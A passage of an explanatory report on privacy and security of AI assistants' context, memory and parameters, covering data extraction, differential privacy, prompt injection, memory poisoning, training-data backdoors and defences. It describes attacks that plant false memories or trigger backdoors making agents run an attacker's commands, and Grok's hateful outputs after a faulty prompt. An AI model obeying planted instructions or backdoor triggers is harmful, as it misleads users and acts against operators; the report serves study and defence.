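$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid q,\, C,\, R(q, M_u))$$

If the entry about the wool allergy is not in $M_u$, no wording of a question can bring it into that user's context. The check runs in code outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. It must cover every way of reading the store, including requests that fetch an entry without searching. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests this with planted secrets and counts entries wrongly returned separately from entries wrongly withheld. Without the second count, a broken search that returned nothing would appear perfectly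 private.

Access rights don't protect private information if the system copies it into an entry that everyone may read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a shared playbook. Another member later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished research direction.

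Gupta and colleagues measured this kind of leak with GPT-5.6 Sol by counting the facts that reached an agent whose user had no right to them, whether through a message or through memory. Without memory, 15% to 28% of the restricted facts leaked, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. When each agent had a private store and could also use a shared one, 36% to 50% leaked. The agents sent fewer messages because they could read the information in memory, so an operator who looked only at messages between agents would have seen an apparent improvement in privacy. With memory, the agents also found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed for their work.

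Whether an entry is private can also depend on the person it describes. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a test for memory shared between users, takes its privacy labels from individual survey responses, so a fact about one user's finances may be private while the same kind of fact about another user is not. A single rule for each category would misclassify some entries.

A memory can also surface in the wrong conversation even if only its owner uses the assistant. The customer is entitled to see all her own entries, but a letter the assistant writes to her landlord for her shouldn't mention her allergy. Gupta and colleagues report that on CIMemories, a benchmark that tests for this, inappropriate disclosures became more common as a user's tasks accumulated.

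Checking entries one at a time can miss information that appears only when several are combined. One saved conversation might mention that a customer visits a clinic every Tuesday, and another that this clinic treats only cancer patients. An assistant with both in its context could state a diagnosis that neither conversation contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a set of 288 invented cases in which a sensitive connection appears only when the agent combines records from different sessions. In tests of six memory systems, the risk depended more on how the retrieved memories connected than on which facts they contained.

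### Why parameters have no equivalent of access rights

Nothing in $\theta$ corresponds to $M_u$. Every request runs through the same parameters, and no group of them is labeled "this customer's allergy", so the software can't leave that fact out for some users and include it for others. It can restrict access to a whole model or adapter. If the shop's software also serves other shops, it could train one adapter per shop and load it only for that shop's requests. But everyone who uses the adapter could still receive any information it had learned from any of that shop's customers.

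The operator can train the model to refuse questions about personal details. This changes what the model tends to output, but the details may still be in its parameters, and later training can make them easier to recall. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested models on 200 real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, excluding addresses that follow a standard pattern based on the person's name. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no personal data.

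When given the names and several attempts, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5% of the addresses before this training and 37% afterwards. The much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 0.5% to 5%. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so they hadn't simply become more willing to guess. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.8%, so a developer who checked only refusals before release would have missed the increase. The experiment covered only one kind of personal data from one American company.

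### What makes a training record extractable

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its parameters store the text in some form, whether or not anyone can extract it. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction. Their standard is to count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. An email address is far shorter, so Zhang and Mireshghallah needed invented addresses for comparison.

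Models memorise only part of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions estimates of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. Repeated sequences are more likely to be memorised. Each time a phone number appears, for example, training can make the model more likely to produce the same digits after the same text.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a private detail must be repeated in training data before a model reproduces it. They fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. The table shows the lowest tested number of repetitions at which a model reproduced at least half of the details. Gradient clipping limits how much any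 one example can contribute to an update.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached |

The shop therefore can't assume that any one number of repetitions is safe for all models. A customer who signed ten messages with her phone number might be at much greater risk than one who wrote once. Removing duplicate messages wouldn't solve this, because her messages all differ and only the phone number repeats. VaultGemma was trained from the start with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each training sequence.

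A small training set can increase the risk in a similar way. The gradient for a dataset is the average of the gradients for its examples, so one complaint contributes 1% of it in a set of 100 and 0.01% in a set of 10,000. Developers also often train on a small set several times.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't always make a model leak more. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a small pathology dataset reduced the total personal data attackers could extract. The paper suggests this happened because new details didn't appear often enough for the model to memorise them. Fine-tuning on a synthetic dataset increased leakage. How often a detail appears during training may therefore matter more than the size of the dataset.

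### Extraction from production models

The largest published extractions from commercial assistants are of books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four assistants the opening of a book and asked them to continue it (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The researchers recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word.

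| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank their overall risk. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers mainly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, and famous books probably appear in training data many times, in full and in quotations. A single customer's complaint would be much harder to recover. Newer models have replaced all four, but in these tests neither safety training nor output filters reliably prevented extraction.

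Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. Liu and colleagues claimed in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine extraction, but rejects that percentage. It includes any run of five matching words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away phrases from the book. The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gave short phrases many chances to match by accident.

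The rest of the context can also affect how much a model reveals from its parameters. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tried to extract Enron contact details from three older models in ten-turn conversations. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages reduced leakage by 74% to 83% when the software cleared the chat history after each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the history. Random passages had much of the same effect, so a large part of the reduction came from having more text in the context. Khaderi and colleagues excluded details that were already in the model's input. These made up 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks, and counting them would have overstated how much came from the parameters.

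### Is a prompt more private than an adapter?

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, compared membership inference on three ways of adapting a model to the same task: putting examples in the prompt, training a low-rank adapter, and training a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed in front of the input while the model's parameters stay frozen. They adjusted the methods to reach similar accuracy. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attack identified 52% of the examples in the prompt, but only about 1% of those used to train the adapter or the soft prompt, which is no better than chance. These figures are for GPT2-XL sorting texts into 14 categories.

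By this measure, the prompt was by far the least private. But to reach the same accuracy, the prompt needed only 4 examples, while the adapter needed 300 and the soft prompt 800. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the privacy gap to this difference, and increasing the prompt to 8 examples did make the attack less successful. Their comparison reflects how people might use the methods, but it doesn't show how well each would protect the same 300 records.

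*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) shows that adapters can leak private information under a stronger attack, which compares the target with a second model trained on similar data. Against ordinary adapters on Pythia 1B, this attack had an AUC of 0.86 on a set of chat conversations and 1.00 on each of five other datasets. A weaker attack on the chat conversations had an AUC of only 0.51, so an adapter that looks private in one test can still fail a stronger one. The benchmark's main results don't include examples in prompts, so they don't reverse the 2023 ranking, but they do mean that the ranking is no longer a good reason to choose an adapter for privacy.

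### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a system produces. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in only one record, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

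A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. The inequality puts a ceiling on membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it can correctly identify at most this share of members (ignoring $\delta$):

| $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attack can identify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

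At $\varepsilon = 5$, the guarantee therefore rules out very little, although actual attacks may do much worse than the ceiling.

The usual method for differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before updating the parameters. If a complaint in the training data would have changed the parameters strongly, clipping limits its effect and the noise hides most of what remains. This protection holds however many questions people ask the finished model. The people who run the training can still see the data.

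With this method at $\varepsilon = 5$, Noor and colleagues couldn't extract any email addresses or phone numbers from their four models, even those repeated 50 times in the training data. The formal guarantee doesn't explain that result, because it only covers single training examples. For a phone number that appears in 50 examples, the effective $\varepsilon$ is up to 50 times as large, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The result is good evidence that the method protects against the attacks they tried, but a better attack might still succeed. The loss of accuracy varied from model to model.

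In Marek and colleagues' benchmark, differential privacy reduced the AUC of the stronger attack on adapters from 0.86–1.00 to 0.59–0.74 at $\varepsilon = 8$, and to 0.50–0.66 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some of the remaining success may have causes other than the private training. When training records are chosen at random, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ limits the AUC to about 0.55, but the benchmark reports values of up to 0.80 for fully fine-tuned models. The training texts may have differed in some other way from the texts left out of training, or the attack's second model may have affected the two groups differently.

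Differential privacy for prompts works differently because there is no training to add noise to. In a common method for classification, the software divides the private examples into groups and asks the model the same question once with each group. It counts the answers as votes, adds noise to the counts and returns the winner. Each example is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. The noise therefore limits what someone who sees the answer can learn about any one example, but the company that runs the model still receives the full text. Every further answer also weakens the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each add up to $\varepsilon = 10$.

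Choi, Cao and colleagues audited such methods with the same canaries they had used against protective instructions. From the rates of true positives (TPR) and false positives (FPR), they calculated the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could explain their success:

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}$$

If an audit finds the canary in 60% of the runs that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. An operator who had promised $\varepsilon = 1$ would know that the method or the software was faulty.

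The measured leakage increased with the theoretical $\varepsilon$, as expected, but levelled off well below it when the theoretical value was high. Splitting the examples into groups caused much of this gap, because it hides individual records even without noise. It also makes the answers worse, since the model sees only some of the examples each time. Accuracy rose until the measured $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.4, then levelled off below that of an ordinary prompt. A related method for longer answers hardly improved when privacy was weakened. It averages the groups' answers as vectors, adds noise, and returns the answer closest to the result from a set that the model wrote without any private examples. The private examples can therefore only influence which of those answers the user gets.

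## How does planted content take hold in each path?

Suppose an attacker wants the shop's assistant to promise refunds with no time limit. They could put the false rule in a document the assistant will read, in the external memory it searches, or in text a developer will later use for training. These methods differ in what the attacker needs access to, how much text the attack takes, how soon it works and how many customers get the wrong answer.

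### Instructions inside a document

Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to summarise a supplier's web page that contains a sentence telling AI assistants how to handle refunds.

This can work because the model processes the supplier's sentence the same way it processes the system prompt. Software can put markers around a document, but the markers are tokens too. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions inside documents, but the attention calculation doesn't enforce this. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues showed that text in web pages, emails and documents could take over an agent that retrieved it.

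To plant content in the context, an attacker only has to get text into something the assistant will read, and one document can be enough. The effect is immediate and normally ends with the session. But an assistant with tools can do lasting damage within one session, because closing the chat doesn't reverse a refund it has paid or take back a customer's address it has emailed to a stranger.

### Five documents among millions

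An attacker who plants text in an external store doesn't need to be involved when the customer asks her question. The best-known early demonstration is PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report that it succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts per targeted question, in a knowledge base of millions of entries.

A large store offers little protection because the search returns only the few best matches. Suppose the genuine refund article has a similarity of 0.96 to a customer's question and a planted article has 0.98. The planted one ranks higher whether the store holds two entries or two million. If the search returns five passages and the attacker wrote all five, the model never receives the genuine article. However, those five texts work only for questions that retrieve them. At five texts per question, an attacker would need 500 to control the answers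 to 100 different questions.

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker can add documents to the store. That is easy if the shop indexes a public forum and hard if only two employees can edit the help centre. Later attacks on agents with memory need less access. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the attacker must control. Most of the survey's authors work for MemTensor, which makes memory software. AgentPoison requires write access to the store, and succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the content poisoned. MINJA requires only ordinary conversations with the agent, which then writes the harmful entry itself. For eTAMP, the attacker only has to change a web page that the agent visits.

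Lin and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates of these attacks, because each study counts success differently. Another attack, InjecMEM, succeeded in 76.6% of the attempts in which the search found the planted entry, but in only 35.6% of all attempts.

### Written, retrieved, used

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately for assistants with saved memories. Their attacker couldn't see or edit the store and took no part in the later conversation. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant, and the aim was to make the assistant save a false memory about that user. For the attack to succeed, three things have to happen:

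$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The researchers combined documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as an invented preference for a brand, and 200 concerned actions, such as where an agent should send exported files. The researchers then tested whether the memories affected new conversations without the document. The table covers six models current in spring 2026. The first two columns are for assistants that save memories themselves with a tool. The last two are for behaviour memories and questions on a related subject.

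| Model | Behaviour memories written | Action memories written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 85% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory, but only about half of those it retrieved affected its answers, so the 99.8% on its own overstates the danger. When the user asked a related question, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 41.0% to 73.9% of the tests with behaviour memories, depending on the model. With unrelated questions, the rate was between 0% and 1%. For action memories, it was 3% to 66% with related tasks and at most 5% with unrelated ones.

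The low rates for unrelated questions limit the harm but make the attack harder to notice. A false memory about refunds may have no visible effect for months, until the user asks about a refund. Some systems have no retrieval step. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing all saved memories in the context, which makes the middle factor 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, but mainly when the memory concerned an action, which it often explicitly refused to save. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the attack succeeded in writing 13.6% of the behaviour memories and 5.5% of the action memories. Once a false memory was in its context, however, Claude used it about as readily as some of the other models did. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of both Claude and ChatGPT, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded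 in the main experiment, so the result confirms that the attack works on the real products but not how often.

The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it was given documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. How an assistant presents documents, and when it stops treating them as trusted, can therefore change the result even if the parameters stay the same.

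### Planted recommendations in real assistants

Some businesses already use the technique for marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt can include an instruction to remember a company as a good one to recommend. In Microsoft's example, a finance director clicks such a button and weeks later gets a biased answer when asking the assistant for advice on cloud providers.

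Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days, according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix. These figures count attempts and don't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people received a biased recommendation.

Unlike in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, the text appears where the user's own message would be, so a rule against saving memories from documents wouldn't necessarily stop it.

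### How the risk adds up over many interactions

An assistant that reads outside content every day gives attackers many chances. Xu and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let $p$ be the probability that one interaction leaves a planted entry in the store where a later search can find it. After $N$ interactions, the probability that this has happened at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

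If $p$ is 0.001 and the assistant has read 1,000 outside documents, the result is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. For any $p$ above zero, the result approaches 100% as the number of documents grows.

The formula assumes that interactions are independent and equally risky, which probably makes the risk look too high for most users. Suppose 10% of users often visit dubious websites and have a $p$ of 0.01, while everyone else has a $p$ of zero. The average is still 0.001. After 1,000 interactions, nearly everyone in the first group has a planted entry and nobody in the second does, so about 10% of all users have one, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. Repeated attacks that use the same template also add less risk than the formula implies, because a model that resists the template once is likely to resist it again.

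The formula also assumes that nobody detects or deletes planted entries. If every entry expires after 100 interactions, the probability that the store contains a planted one at any moment is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. A check that blocks two-thirds of planted entries before the software saves them would reduce $p$ to about 0.00033, and the result for 1,000 interactions to 28%. Lin and colleagues also describe attacks that get the agent to write the entry again during later memory updates, which makes deletion less effective.

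Xu and colleagues say that the model doesn't estimate risk in real deployments. The value of 0.001 is only an example, and a planted entry has to be retrieved and used before it does harm. The formula is more useful for comparing protective measures than for predicting how many assistants will be compromised.

### 250 documents in a training set

To poison the parameters, an attacker has to get text into a training set. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of images and captions, for about $60.

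In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of clean text.

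The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token and is high for text that makes no sense. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for models of every size, but with 100 the attack didn't work.

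The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens each on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, but the attack worked similarly well.

One plausible explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text. In a second experiment, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model needed more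 examples in total when many were put in the same training step, which fits the suggestion that the number of poisoned steps matters.

The language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the training. They compared only three mixtures and couldn't say why some backdoors last longer than others.

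In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which it complied if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. So if the shop buys training conversations from a contractor, it can't rely on a large number of clean examples to cancel out a few hundred poisoned ones.

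The main limitation is that the planted behaviour, writing gibberish, is simple, and most attackers would want something more useful to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that turn a raw model into an assistant. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

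### Harmful actions need more poison

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attack's efficiency (how little data it needs) from its persistence (how well it survives later training and other changes). Souly and colleagues mainly tested efficiency. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested persistence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a much more harmful behaviour but smaller models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that work in a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command on the user's machine.

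Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly half a million documents. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 50.9% of attempts. The researchers emphasise a higher figure of 92.7%, the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. That is a reasonable measure if many users encounter the trigger or one agent encounters it many times. With a different kind of trigger, the two figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

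With 250 documents, this attack never succeeded in any run. With 2,500, the best result was success in 0.07% of attempts, in a single training run. The 250-document result therefore doesn't carry over to this attack. Hu and colleagues both made the behaviour more complicated and changed the later training, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from each.

Larger models were more vulnerable, with attack success on the 32-attempt measure rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested has only 4 billion parameters.

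*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite pattern for poison that needs no trigger. Comments planted in public discussions made models favour one name over another. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This may be because a general preference influences ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning can change it, whereas clean training never activates a backdoor. Neither study tested this explanation.

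An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general does have to control a larger share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text follows an approximate power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. Adding clean text reduces this kind of damage because it lowers $\varepsilon$.

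### Easier to reach or easier to inspect?

| | Context | External memory | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | Any text the assistant reads | The store, or text from which the assistant saves memories | Text on which a developer trains |
| Amount that worked in tests | One document | One document for a false memory; five per question in PoisonedRAG | 250 documents for gibberish; about half a million for reliable harmful commands |
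| When the effect appears | In the same session | In any later session that retrieves the entry | After training, whenever the trigger appears |
| Who is affected | The people in that conversation | One user if the store is private, everyone if it is shared | Everyone who uses that copy of the model |

Xu and colleagues argue that external memory is more exposed than parameters. An assistant that saves memories automatically can make a single injected sentence persist. To change the parameters, an attacker also has to get past whatever selection and testing a developer does before training and release. But because external memory is easier to inspect and clean, Xu and colleagues conclude only that the two paths are open to attack under different conditions, not that either is safer.

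Planted content is easier to find in a store than in a model's parameters. An employee can find the false refund rule in a store with a text search. In contrast, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, and never produced the attacker's command on a test set of ordinary command-line requests. A developer who ran only these tests would not detect the poisoning.

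But someone has to read the entry and recognise that it is false. An employee would notice an unlimited refund period. If the entry says that a customer prefers a certain brand, only she knows whether that is true, and she may never open the list of saved memories. Other entries are harmless on their own and mislead the model only in combination.

The shop should probably expect more attacks on external memory than on the parameters, because customers and websites add text to that memory all day. A successful attack on the parameters would be rarer but would reach every customer and be much harder to find. The comparison changes if the shop trains its model on stored conversations, because anyone who can write to the memory can then also influence the parameters.

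### Defences at the point of writing

The most direct way to protect a store is to check each entry before saving it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this defense with 1,227 attacks on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It distinguishes attacks that use one openly false entry, attacks that spread the false claim over several harmless-looking entries, and attacks that use dormant entries, which matter only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model did what the attacker wanted and, in the last column, the percentage of tasks it got right when there was no attack.

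| Defence | All attacks | One entry | Several entries | Dormant entry | Normal tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each entry before writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Search prefers reliable sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
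| Combined checks at writing and retrieval | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording (perplexity) | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |

The consistency check stopped most of the openly false entries with almost no effect on normal work. It did worse on the other two kinds because an entry may contain nothing wrong when it is written. Preferring reliable sources during the search helped mainly against attacks spread over several entries, probably because the model needs every piece for the attack to work and the search now misses some. The standard perplexity filter stopped few attacks and made the models fail at a third of their normal tasks.

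A strict consistency check might also reject legitimate changes, a problem these averages may not show. When the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, for example, the new entry contradicts the old ones. The shop therefore needs a separate, authorised way to make such changes.

Gao and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can adapt. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore let the attacker adjust the template to each of two defences that work through the assistant's instructions. The first is a system prompt, written by the prompt-rewriting software GEPA, that tells the assistant not to save memories from outside content. The second combines simpler instructions of this kind with markers around every outside document. The table shows how many false behaviour memories the assistants still saved.

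| Model | No defence | GEPA prompt | GEPA prompt, adapted attack | Instructions and markers | Instructions and markers, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
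| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

Both defences worked almost perfectly for Claude and Gemini. For Kimi, the GEPA prompt seemed effective until the attacker adapted, and for DeepSeek, neither defence withstood the attacks. Operators therefore need to test a defence on the model they will use, against an attacker who knows about the defence. With the GEPA prompt, the assistants still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

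Another option is to look for attacks in the model's internal vectors. Simple classifiers trained on these vectors distinguished poisoned from harmless documents with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. This requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model usually doesn't have.

For document stores, Lin and colleagues describe RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. This resembles the voting method for private prompts, since one planted passage can change only its own answer. RobustRAG can guarantee a minimum answer quality if the number of planted passages stays below a limit, but combining the answers doesn't help if an attacker has written all five passages that the search returns.

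There is less evidence on defences for training data. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, because a small number can be enough to create a simple backdoor. Their poisoned documents also looked like ordinary prose, so a filter would have little to detect. They recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by limiting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky commands. Such checks don't depend on how the planted content got in. If the shop's payment software rejects refunds after 14 days, an attacker may still get the assistant to promise a late refund, but the assistant can't pay it.

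## How is a bad instruction or stored memory undone?

Suppose someone at the shop types "40 days" instead of "14 days" into the assistant's system prompt. Correcting the line takes a minute, and the next request includes the correct rule. But by then the assistant may have promised late refunds to a dozen customers, and a memory service may have saved some of those promises.

### Changing the prompt back

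Once the shop restores the old line, new conversations get the same answers as before the mistake. In conversations already under way, the model still receives its earlier message stating 40 days along with the corrected rule, so the shop also needs to end those sessions or delete the wrong messages.

Leaving the mistake in the history is risky because models vary in how well they recover. *Recovery-Bench* tests agents by starting them with the action history of a failed attempt. They performed markedly differently than in a fresh context. GPT-5, for instance, did relatively poorly from a clean start but much better in the recovery tests. A restart should also clear any saved key-value cache. Lin and colleagues describe a system in which reusing a cache led to different decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the cache still carried information from the context in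 which it was built.

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had to correct Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, after it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 had brought outdated instructions back into use. xAI looked for the responsible lines with ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking how the replies changed. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

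The Grok update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt. The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), so the company could fix it without retraining.

Removing the instructions didn't remove what Grok had already written. xAI also deleted posts, KnowTechie reported, but the name "MechaHitler" had become a meme. About a week later, xAI found that when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and the results could include "MechaHitler", which brought the old output back into the context. Willison (2025) documented that xAI changed the prompt again, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

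Reverting a prompt is quick only if someone knows which line is at fault. In February 2025, users read Grok's prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said it reverted the line immediately, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic had a harder case in April 2026, when it added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep answers short. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Two other changes also made the product worse that spring, including a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Anthropic wrote on its engineering blog that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because each change affected different users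 at different times.

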